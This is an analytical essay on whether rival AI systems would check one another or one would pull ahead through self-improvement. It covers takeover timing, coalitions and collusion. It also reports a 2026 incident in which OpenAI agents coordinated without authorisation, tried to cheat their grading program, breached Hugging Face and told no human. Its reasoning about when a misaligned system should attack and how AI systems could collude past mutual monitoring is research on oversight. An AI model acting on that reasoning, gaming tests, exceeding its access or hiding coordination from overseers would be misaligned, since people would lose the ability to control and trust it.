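Copying removes another ordinary limit on growth. A growing company has to recruit and supervise people with their own interests, whereas an AI system could run more copies of itself. Barnett replies that copies will not automatically act as one agent. Developers train different versions for different purposes, and each copy might care about its own success rather than the others'. Copies also need computers, many of which belong to other people, and someone who steals the program can copy it as easily as its owner can.

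The answer also depends on which cases one chooses. Barnett's examples compare people and human organisations with one another, under laws that often restrict monopolies. A list that included species would contain the early form of life that Hanson mentioned, which left no rivals, and humans, who have far more power than all the other apes together. It is not obvious whether a superintelligence among weaker systems would be more like a large company or a new species. Barnett's statistics are a good guide for AI systems that grow at roughly the speed of businesses. But none of his examples doubled in capability several times before its rivals caught up, so the statistics are a poor guide for AI systems that do.

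### Whether self-improvement will be fast enough

Millidge doubts that a leader in AI will escape its competitors. In an essay published in January 2026, he argues that this could happen only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than the length of its lead. Yudkowsky's older picture assumed doublings within seconds or hours, partly because people imagined a machine thinking at the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of steps a second. Present language models produce at most a few thousand tokens, or fragments of words, a second, and training a new model commonly takes three to six months. A company with a six-month lead could therefore complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rival began.

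He also expects each round to yield less. Researchers have found that each further reduction of the same size in a language model's errors requires multiplying the resources used to train it. Algorithms seem to have improved by a fairly constant percentage each year, even though the number of people working on them has grown rapidly. If progress becomes harder in this way, the leader slows down as it advances and its followers catch up in relative terms. Chips, data centres and power supplies also take months or years to build, however intelligent the designer.

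This evidence is indirect. The errors are in predicting text, and a small reduction in them can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. The record of algorithmic progress comes from research led by people, while an AI system that could do the research would add to the workforce as it improved. Millidge leans only weakly against a runaway. He notes that he may be relying too much on how AI companies work today, and that a system might learn to improve its skills or the software around it without training a new model from scratch.

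Even a far more intelligent system would have to turn its intelligence into control before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks that winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would take too long. Sabotaging competing laboratories' computers would be much faster, and he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at it, so his case depends heavily on those laboratories being well defended. But such defences would also prevent a trustworthy leader from disabling a dangerous competitor.

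A leader might instead win gradually, by using a small advantage to gather more resources and so grow faster. Players of strategy games such as *Civilization* usually respond to this by uniting against whoever is ahead, and Millidge expects AI systems to do the same. If the leader has a strength of 40 and three others have 20 each, it can beat any one of them but not all three together. But the leader could offer one of them a favoured place, and the two would then have 60 against 40. The junior partner might discover too late that the offer was temporary, as the allies of Cortés did. Coalitions are an obstacle to domination, but they form reliably only if the weaker powers trust one another more than they trust the leader.

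### Why rivals might force an early attack

Competition could also deprive a misaligned system of the time it needs to prepare. In many stories of AI takeover, a machine behaves well for years while it gathers money and knowledge, and attacks only when it is sure to win. One writer on AI risk has objected that waiting would be too risky for the machine if other misaligned systems were appearing all the time. If each wanted to use the whole world for a different purpose, they would be enemies of one another as well as of people, and the result would be a "battle royale". A system's own successor might be among its enemies, since developers regularly replace AI models and may give the new ones different goals.

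Suppose a system would have a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity if it attacked today, and would then have to fight every other misaligned system on equal terms. If its chance against humanity doubles each year while the number of such systems grows by half, it does better to wait. After six years it would have a 64 per cent chance of defeating humanity and would be one of about eleven contenders, so its chance of defeating everyone would be 5.6 per cent. If instead its chance against humanity grows by half each year and the number of systems doubles, its overall chance of winning falls every year, and its best choice is to attack at once, despite a 99 per cent chance of failure. A world full of slowly improving systems would therefore see many failed attacks, and people could learn of the danger from each one.

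Even a small chance of success matters when there are many attempts. If a hundred systems each attacked independently with a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. To lower that probability, people would have to learn from early failures fast enough to reduce the odds for later attackers, and even a failed attack could kill many people. The most dangerous systems, which are those that improved fastest, would still do better to wait.

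The systems might also avoid the fight. A system that wanted to fill the world with red paperclips and one that wanted blue ones could agree to divide it in proportion to their strength, if each could verify that the other would keep the bargain. Competition would then no longer force either to attack people before it was ready. The argument from competition is strongest for systems that want everything and cannot trust one another, and weaker for systems with more modest aims, which have less reason to fight.

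### What has to be in place first

Hanson, Barnett and Millidge describe conditions that might hold without anyone planning them: knowledge leaks, power stays divided, and research takes time. Drexler's defence would exist only if someone built it, and he assumes that nobody opposes the preparations. A hostile system that was already strong could corrupt the design contests or attack before the defences were finished. Whether there would be enough time depends on how long before dangerous agents the useful services arrive, and on how quickly people use those services.

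*Framework for a Hypercapable World* suggests that analysts and officials could save some of that time by working out the defensive strategy now, without their leaders' agreement. A government that changed its mind late would then have a plan ready, and AI-assisted manufacturing might let it build defences much faster than any state can today. But a plan alone cannot detect or stop an attack, so the leaders would still have to change their minds before one came.

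They would also have to decide who controls the surveillance and enforcement. Drexler calls for impartial security services that protect everyone, whatever hostile actors want. If a single authority ran these services worldwide, it would be close to a singleton, even if it used its power only to keep the peace. If several governments each ran their own, they would have to trust one another not to use what they learned to plan an attack. In later essays, Drexler proposes technical ways to reveal evidence of a threat while keeping other information secret, such as filtering inspectors' questions and requiring several parties to approve access.

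Such arrangements could limit what inspectors see, but they do not settle who may change the rules or what happens when a powerful state refuses inspection. Drexler acknowledges but leaves open three questions that his plan raises: how permanent such a constitutional order should be, how many different legal systems could exist within it, and how powerful, cautious governments would come to accept it.

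## The case that many AI systems would not protect people

Drexler's defences and Millidge's coalitions both depend on capable AI systems siding with people, or at least obstructing anyone who attacks people. Someone could accept that rival AI systems will be numerous, close together and roughly equal, and still doubt that they would do either.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He doesn't think a balance of power between the many companies and governments with AI would prevent this if AI systems collectively had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them,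 though he considers it a reasonable answer to many horror stories about new military technology.

In his reply, he asks readers to assume that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow them, and then considers what would follow. Some readers objected that systems developed separately would presumably want different things, and would have to compete for any human helpers they needed. The objection is fair, but years of visible rivalry would not prove that the systems would never unite against people. As Karnofsky points out, people in civil wars and revolutions can quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance to coordinate and win.

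A balance of power among AI systems could also fail to protect people even if the systems never allied against them. The systems might settle their differences at people's expense without any hostility, and a system too weak to take control might still be able to cause great destruction.

### Bargains that leave people out

In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared that the others would grow too strong. They kept the balance of power by dividing Poland among themselves in three partitions between 1772 and 1795, until no Polish state was left. None of the three dominated the others, but the balance did not protect Poland.

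Powerful AI systems could reach a similar settlement over land, energy and computers. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein are more hopeful, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Whether people could do the same depends on whether any coalition would need them.

Suppose that any coalition with more than half of all power makes the world's decisions, and that people have 4 per cent of that power while four AI systems have 24 per cent each. If the systems split two against two, each side has 48 per cent and people decide the outcome. The four systems can line up for or against a proposal in sixteen ways, and six of these are even splits. Each AI system is also decisive in six of the sixteen ways the other players can line up. People would therefore have as much influence as a system six times as strong.

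A small change removes that influence. If five systems have 19 per cent each and people have the remaining 5 per cent, any three systems have a majority of 57 per cent. Two systems and people together have only 43 per cent. People can therefore never change the result, although they have slightly more power than before.

Even in the favourable case, people would need the systems to bargain with them as readily as with one another. Two AI systems might reach a deal in seconds, and might be able to inspect each other's programs to check that both intend to keep it. A deal with a parliament would take months and might not survive the next election.

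### Systems that could destroy without ruling

A balance of power works best against those who have something to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders had moved from predicting the end of the world to trying to bring it about. Their attacks with chemical and biological weapons killed dozens of people and harmed thousands. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) uses the cult to illustrate a danger that does not depend on any machine taking control. He thinks the main problem with superintelligence is the destructive power it would give to whoever uses it, whether a person or the machine itself.

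Nielsen's central worry is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and use, and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90 per cent of it. Nobody knows of one today. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and researchers who had been working towards them have publicly stopped. He expects superintelligence to find such recipes much sooner than people would, and to reduce the skill needed to use them.

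Rivals offer little protection against an attacker that wants to destroy rather than conquer. They can deter a conqueror by making its losses outweigh its gains, but this does not work on an attacker willing to die, and retaliation would come too late for the victims. A destroyer also does not have to overcome every rival, as a conqueror does, because it can succeed if just one of them misses something.

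Nielsen does not think that aligned systems, whose goals match those of the people they serve, would solve the problem, because those people want different things. Unless one organisation gains total dominance, others will build superintelligence too, and some will want it without safeguards. Armies are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge, and developers can adapt the techniques used to make a model safe to make a less restricted one.

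The argument depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and whether anyone could defend against it. Nielsen gives a good reason for hope when he imagines asking people in 5000 BCE what would happen if everyone had a thousand times as much destructive power. They would have predicted disaster and been wrong, because law and government improved. But he thinks it would be foolish to assume institutions will improve quickly enough this time. Drexler's proposed contest between designers of attacks and designers of defences is meant to address this danger, but it helps only if the participants find the recipe before somebody else uses it.

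### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless argue that many superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side and can speak and act for it.

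They hold this view tentatively. Most of their paper is about which outcome is more likely, given how long attacks and defences take to prepare. They concede that long wars between AI systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty", and that if such wars were common enough, people might be safer taking a one-time risk on a single system.

The thought experiment uses the law of large numbers to infer that a tenth of the population will be aligned if each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. This inference requires the systems' chances of being aligned to be roughly independent. With ten independent systems, the chance that all of them are misaligned is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one ally is about 65 per cent. If the systems are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten are aligned or none is, the chance of at least one ally is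 only 10 per cent, the same as with a single system.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If three companies build the ten systems, and each company's systems all turn out alike, there are only three independent draws, and the chance of at least one ally is 27 per cent.

There are reasons to expect AI systems from different companies to share flaws. Companies train their models on much the same human writing, and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. They also use similar methods. One of the most important is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If this method tends to teach models to please their raters rather than to be honest, it will tend to do so at every company that uses it. Researchers also carry their habits from one company to another, and competition gives every company the same reasons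 to hurry.

However, AI systems with the same flaw may still have conflicting goals. The same mistake in training might lead two systems to each value its own survival above everything else. Both would be misaligned, and each would still be a threat to the other. Shared flaws make it less likely that any system would side with people, but they do not by themselves unite the misaligned systems.

People's safety also depends on how many aligned systems they need as allies, or what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "critical mass". If people need at least two allies out of ten systems, and each system's alignment is independent of the others', they have a 26 per cent chance of getting enough. If they need three, the chance falls to 7 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent they would have with a single system. In a very large population of independent systems, almost exactly a tenth will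 be aligned, so people are nearly certain to be safe if a twentieth is enough and nearly certain to be in trouble if they need a fifth. The thought experiment doesn't specify the threshold, which probably depends on how hard it is to defend people compared with attacking them.

One ally might not be enough. The others might outvote it, as in the example with five systems, or it might be loyal to its owners and indifferent to everyone else. It would also have to keep succeeding. In an online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant pointed out that after the first very capable system turns out well, every later one must also turn out well or be stopped by existing systems.

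For the kind of destruction that Nielsen fears, independence can make matters worse. Suppose developers improve so much that each system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. With ten independent systems, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is misaligned. If one is enough to cause a catastrophe, people would be better off with perfectly correlated systems, which would have a 90 per cent chance of all being aligned. So whether variety among AI systems is good for people depends on whether one aligned system is enough to protect them or one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

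### Why AI systems might act together

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people who rely on AI systems to check one another can readily prevent those systems from colluding against them. If several systems answer the same question or review each other's work, a joint deception works only when all of them take part and their answers are consistent, so one honest answer could expose the rest. Developers can make such deception harder by choosing systems with different training and information, giving them no memory of earlier exchanges and no private way to communicate, and rewarding some of them for finding faults in the others' work.

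This strategy also relies on the reviewers deciding independently. If each of ten reviewers has an 80 per cent chance of joining a deception, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten join is about 11 per cent. If they always decide alike, the chance stays at 80 per cent however many reviewers there are. Most arguments for expecting collusion are reasons to think that AI systems would decide alike, or that they could trust one another in situations where people could not.

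In the simplest case, the AI systems are copies of the same model, and an argument that persuades one copy to mislead its users will probably persuade the rest. But Barnett pointed out that copies need not share an aim, since two copies of a chess program playing each other will each try to win. Drexler would add that nobody has to rely on copies. Using models from several developers costs more, though, and a company may not want a competitor's model to read its confidential work.

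Two systems with different goals might be able to merge by building a successor that pursues a mixture of both goals, weighted by each system's strength, and giving it everything they control. Governments can't do this, and their treaties often fail because neither side trusts the other to keep them. A series of mergers could replace many powers with one without any fighting. But each system would have to check that the successor had the agreed goals, and nobody can yet reliably read the goals of a large neural network from its internal workings. The systems would also have to control their own programs and hardware, which companies now own. And if Barnett is right that trade is usually more beneficial than conquest, people who own things the systems want could demand that the compromise include their interests.

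AI systems might also share a grievance, because they own nothing and people can shut them down or retrain them. That could unite systems that otherwise agree on little. However, people with a shared grievance often fail to revolt because each would rather let others take the risk. Barnett's argument about conquest also applies to a coalition. If the law allowed AI systems to trade and keep what they earned, the successful ones would have something to lose by rebelling. But the same rights would give more resources to any system that still wanted to rebel.

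The argument from decision theory is the hardest to answer by cutting off communication between AI systems. Two AI systems watch each other, and each can report the other's misconduct or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets 3 units of whatever it values. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Against a stranger, reporting is better whatever the stranger does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than nothing. But a system that faces an exact copy of itself, with the same information, can conclude that the copy will make the same choice. The only possible results are then 3 each or 1 each, so it stays silent.

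Different training and information would weaken this reasoning, because neither system could be sure that the other would think as it did. Developers could also change the rewards. If both systems got 4 when both reported, even exact copies would do better by reporting. Changing the rewards works only if the developers know what the systems value, and a misaligned system is by definition one whose values they got wrong.

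### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together on an attack that nobody had asked them to carry out. The following month, METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI, whose models were responsible for the attack, published a technical report the same month.

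OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a running instance of a model with its own task. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed were among those 198.

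On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found it, and within a few hours more than fifty had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its internal systems and private data.

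Most of the agents were looking for information about the program that would mark their work, so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents did not want to harm Hugging Face. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found the intent to cheat in 97 of them, while 21 also mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail.

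The agents divided their work much as a large organisation would. One of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine out of thirty randomly chosen agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing plans, and some later began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. They often coordinated poorly, overwriting one another's work or allowing only forty seconds for a veto.

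Some agents also gave up their own chances to help the others, by running experiments that could end their run or make their task impossible. METR noticed no agents that took what others had learned and contributed nothing, although theories of collective action would predict such agents. The sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many volunteers had little time left or believed that the marking program would fail them anyway. One agent cancelled an experiment because it might have lowered its own chance of passing, but another agreed to end its run early, with a large budget remaining, after others urged it to.

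### What the other agents did to stop it

The agents did very little to restrain one another. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

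None of the 1,200 agents tried to tell a human. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. If each had independently had a 1 per cent chance of telling a human, the probability that none would do so would have been about six in a million. Either the chance was far below 1 per cent, or the agents were too alike for their number to matter. Both possibilities weaken the hope that at least one AI system in a large enough crowd will speak up.

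The agents also failed to correct one another's mistakes. They believed that the marking program would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set it up to do so. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, and they could apparently have submitted them and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the supposed check, because they had read the same paper about the test and drawn the same conclusion.

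Training probably explains much of this likeness. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, here with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says it means to isolate agents in most of its training and testing, and lets them delegate work to one another only in some cases. But when the company reviewed its training records, it found that agents had occasionally invented their own ways to communicate and that training had reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

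This is good evidence for part of Karnofsky's argument. Copies of one model, and of a related model from the same developer, can find each other and pursue a joint aim that their developer would have forbidden, without planning it in advance and without any hostility towards people. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last we get.

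The incident is weaker evidence against Drexler, because hardly any of his precautions were in place. The agents were nearly identical, they shared a channel and a lasting record of what others had said, and none had the job of looking for misconduct. Afterwards, OpenAI gave records of the incident to a separate AI reviewer, of the kind it offers customers, and found in preliminary tests that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. So a system assigned to check others may behave quite differently from one that merely works alongside them.

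The investigation also gives a reason to be cautious about AI reviewers. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Even without colluding, a reviewer can fail to protect people because it finds the same excuses convincing as the agent it reviews.

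### Systems from rival developers

The incident is much weaker evidence about how AI systems from competing companies would treat one another, because the two models involved were both OpenAI's. On 19 July, agents running on another of the company's internal models found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. One group of agents can therefore benefit from another's work without any agreement between them. Agents from a competing company could presumably have used the same keys.

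METR also notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. Several developers' training methods may therefore produce this habit, which would support the idea that their systems share flaws. The reports do not show whether agents from two developers would trust each other enough to work together.

Agents with different training might find it harder to communicate. The investigators were surprised by how quickly agents understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggested this was because the agents were instances of the same or similar models doing similar work. However, the messages were mostly abbreviated English, which a capable language model from another company could probably learn to read.

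A bigger difference is that the agents in July had almost no reason to compete. If one of them found a general way to cheat, all of them could use it, and no agent's success took anything from another. Rival powers would often have reason to compete, because territory, customers and computing power that go to one are not available to the rest. A more relevant experiment would put systems from several developers in the same environment and reward each for exposing the others' misconduct, but also give them a chance to gain more by keeping quiet together. The result would matter to anyone who plans to use one company's AI to supervise another's.

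## How strong self-improvement must be for one system to pull away

Rival AI systems can restrain a leader or bargain with it only while they have comparable strength. Self-improvement could end that parity, but an intelligence explosion alone would not. If one project's system is twice as capable as its closest rival, and both begin to improve ten times faster on the same day, then a year later both will be far more capable, but the first will still be only twice as capable as the second.

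To pull away, a system has to improve faster than its followers for long enough to open a large gap. This could happen if its developer automated research before anyone else did. It could also happen if a system's rate of improvement rose with its capability, because the leader would then improve fastest. Yudkowsky's argument for a runaway machine relied on the second mechanism, and economists who study innovation have an equation that gives the conditions for it.

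### When better AI means more researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply the equation to AI. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. With a constant to set the units, it reads:

dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power, or "compute". If *A* doubles, they can train an equally good model with half the compute, or run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips. Training and running efficiency may not improve together, but the equation uses *A* for both. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which *A* rises. *R* is the total effective labour that people and AI systems put into improving the software, and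 *k* is the constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41 per cent faster, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries become harder to make. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software doubles.

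While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Growth accelerates as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means *r* exceeds 1.

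If *r* is 2, doubling the research eventually makes the software four times as efficient. The company can then run four times as many automated researchers, which is more than the initial doubling, so the next round of improvement is bigger. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the research makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, and each round is smaller than the last.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the accelerating case with average values from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the previous one, so nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. If the two values were swapped, each doubling would take about 31 per cent longer than the last, and nine would take more than twelve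 years.

### What becomes of a four-month lead

Suppose two projects have the same number of chips and their software follows the same path, with the follower four months behind. If the software doubles in quality every four months, the leader's software is always twice as good as the follower's.

Suppose growth accelerates along the curve A = 1/(T − t), where *t* is the date in years and *T* is the date when the curve would reach infinity. The equation produces this curve when automated researchers do the work and λ exceeds β by 1.

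| Time before T | Leader's A | Follower's A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1 month | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 0.1 month (about three days) | 120 | 2.9 | 41 |

The follower accelerates throughout but still falls behind in relative terms. Each doubling takes the leader less time than the last, so a fixed delay of four months spans more and more doublings.

No real software could follow this curve to the end. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into computational and physical limits. If *A* cannot exceed 100, the leader reaches that limit about four days before *T*, when its software is 34 times as good as the follower's. The leader then stops improving while the follower catches up. The ratio falls to 18 after two months, 9 after three, and 1 after four, when the follower reaches the same limit. The extreme gap may last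 only about as long as the original lead, unless the leader uses those months to disable its rival or seize something the rival cannot take back.

The values from Ho and Whitfill lead to a similar result. After nine doublings, the leader's software would be more than twenty times as good as that of a project four months behind, although the two started less than one doubling apart. The practical effect is hard to judge, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough conversion. It estimates that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. A twentyfold advantage is then worth about 20 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. A gap of about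 20 points could decide many contests between two AI systems with equal computing power, but it is much less clear whether it would let one of them overpower the rest of the world combined.

A lead can also widen when *r* is exactly 1, if one project automates its research first. Suppose full automation shortens the doubling time from four months to one, and the follower automates four months after the leader. In those four months the leader's software doubles four times and the follower's once, so a twofold lead becomes sixteenfold. The lead then stays at sixteenfold, because both are doubling every month. If *r* is below 1, both later slow down and the gap shrinks again. A second model of the feedback loop, from the research organisation Forethought, also has a separate quantity for the initial speed-up, because *r* determines only how the pace changes afterwards.

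The first jump in the size of the research workforce could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI researcher needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about twenty million of them, though the estimate ranges from two million to two hundred million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. However, if all twenty million wanted to run experiments on the same chips, they would spend most of their time waiting.

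### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90 per cent ranges are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fades.

The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when researchers working on the same problems usually get in one another's way. One explanation is that computing power was also growing quickly in the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that *r* would be lower if compute stayed fixed, as it does in the model.

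Other flaws could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat greater capability as equivalent to more researchers, though one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. Another flaw, which could bias the result in either direction, is that the estimates measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field.

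Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI systems took over AI research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence against a runaway, but it doesn't rule one out. Chan and colleagues' illustration also assumes that ideas get harder to find, with a β of about 1, but progress still accelerates because λ is larger than β.

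Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure by a simpler method. If progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They estimate that efficiency has tripled each year and that staff and experimental compute have too, so the ratio is 1. Their research input includes compute, while Ho and Whitfill count only people. Doubling both people and compute should achieve at least as much as doubling people alone, so Cunningham and colleagues should have found the higher figure. They found the lower one, which suggests that nobody yet knows *r* well enough to say whether it is above or below the threshold.

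### Chips, experiments and time

The main objection to using the equation is that it has no term for chips. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training of its products.

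*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the effect of adding research labour depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. If the two substitute perfectly, effective research is their average. A company that starts with 1 unit of each and acquires a million units of labour then has about 500,000 units of effective research, even with no new chips. If the two complement each other, effective research might instead be 2/(1/L + 1/C), where *L* is labour and *C* is compute. With one unit of compute, ten units of labour then give 1.8 units of research, and a million give just under 2. In that case, automated researchers could at most double the pace of progress without more compute.

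Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which world is closer to the truth by studying how AI companies responded when the relative prices of researchers and compute changed. On the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but remains possible if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments and extrapolate. In the first case, more efficient algorithms would not remove the obstacle by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Companies already extrapolate from very small models, but some ideas that help at a large scale do little at a small one, and it is unclear how much better the extrapolation could get.

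A related problem is that some of the most valuable algorithms help only on large training runs. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software level and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising the software level from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. The company with the best algorithms might therefore be unable to use them, and could be behind a rival with worse algorithms but more chips.

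If chips are the limit, AI could still help produce more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which software, hardware and other research support one another and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. This route gives a single system less chance to pull away, because six years is much longer than a lead of a few months and the growth depends on chip factories and power companies that sell to everybody. But a leading company can have a smaller feedback loop, in which better models bring in more revenue and the company uses it to buy more chips than its rivals can afford.

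Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Improvements in software, chip design and chip production create feedback loops that run at different speeds, and developers will probably automate the faster loops first. According to the note, if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the intelligence explosion will probably run mainly on software, which raises the risk that one government or laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage. An explosion that began later would probably be slower.

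Time could be a bottleneck even with unlimited chips. The equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next, but, as Millidge objected, each new model takes months to train. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed for each cycle of improvement quickly shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. Suppose that each generation takes four months, and that successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After sixteen months the leader has improved 1,024-fold and a project four months behind it has improved 64-fold, so the leader is 16 times as capable. The gap takes more than a year to grow this large, which gives the rival three or four chances to notice and respond.

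Developers might shorten the loop by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training itself more efficient, but people are harder to speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up only part of a process. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go only five times faster. A company could go faster by not reviewing the code, and a leader under pressure from close competitors would have the strongest reason to do so.

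### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems now do much of the work inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures according to which AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. When the company compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

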